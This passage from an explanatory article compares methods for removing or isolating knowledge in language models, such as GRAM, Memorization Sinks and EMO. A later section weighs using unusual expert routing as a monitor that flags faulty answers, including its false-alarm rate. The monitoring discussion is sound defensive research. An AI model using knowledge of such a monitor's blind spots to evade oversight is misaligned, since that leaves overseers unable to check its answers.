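GRAM also removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when Roland and colleagues deleted half of the labels. The GRAM model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had done 60% of its full training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even the 60% doesn't mean that most of the specialist knowledge remained, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general knowledge of English and science.

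All these methods except EMO need some labels that consistently identify the right text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns dedicated neurons to individual text sequences, so that a developer can remove what the model memorised from repeated text. Every copy of a sequence has to activate the same neurons. When the labels were inconsistent half the time, the method isolated memorised text less well. EMO needs no labels, but its developers can't choose in advance which subjects will get separate experts.

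### Unexpected experts as a warning sign

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that EMO's expert groups could help people monitor a model, though this is untested. If the model answered a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages, someone could inspect the answer more closely. Cloud and colleagues similarly suggested watching for activity in a section that holds a dangerous ability.

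Deciding which experts count as unexpected is difficult. Branch-Train-MiX normally sent grade-school mathematics to the code expert, and a word problem about selling eggs might reasonably use experts for stories. A monitor would need to learn which experts each kind of question usually uses instead of relying on the experts' labels.

False alarms could also outnumber real problems. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is faulty, and unusual routing occurs in half of the faulty answers and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the monitor would flag 50 faulty ones and 1,998 sound ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right. The monitor might still be useful for choosing which answers to check, but not for rejecting them automatically.

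Researchers could test the idea by collecting sound and faulty answers to the same questions and comparing how often the model uses unusual experts for each kind. They should also compare the monitor with a simple classifier that reads only the text. EMO's routing largely follows a document's subject, which is usually obvious from the words, so the routing record would add useful information only if it helped detect faults that the classifier misses.
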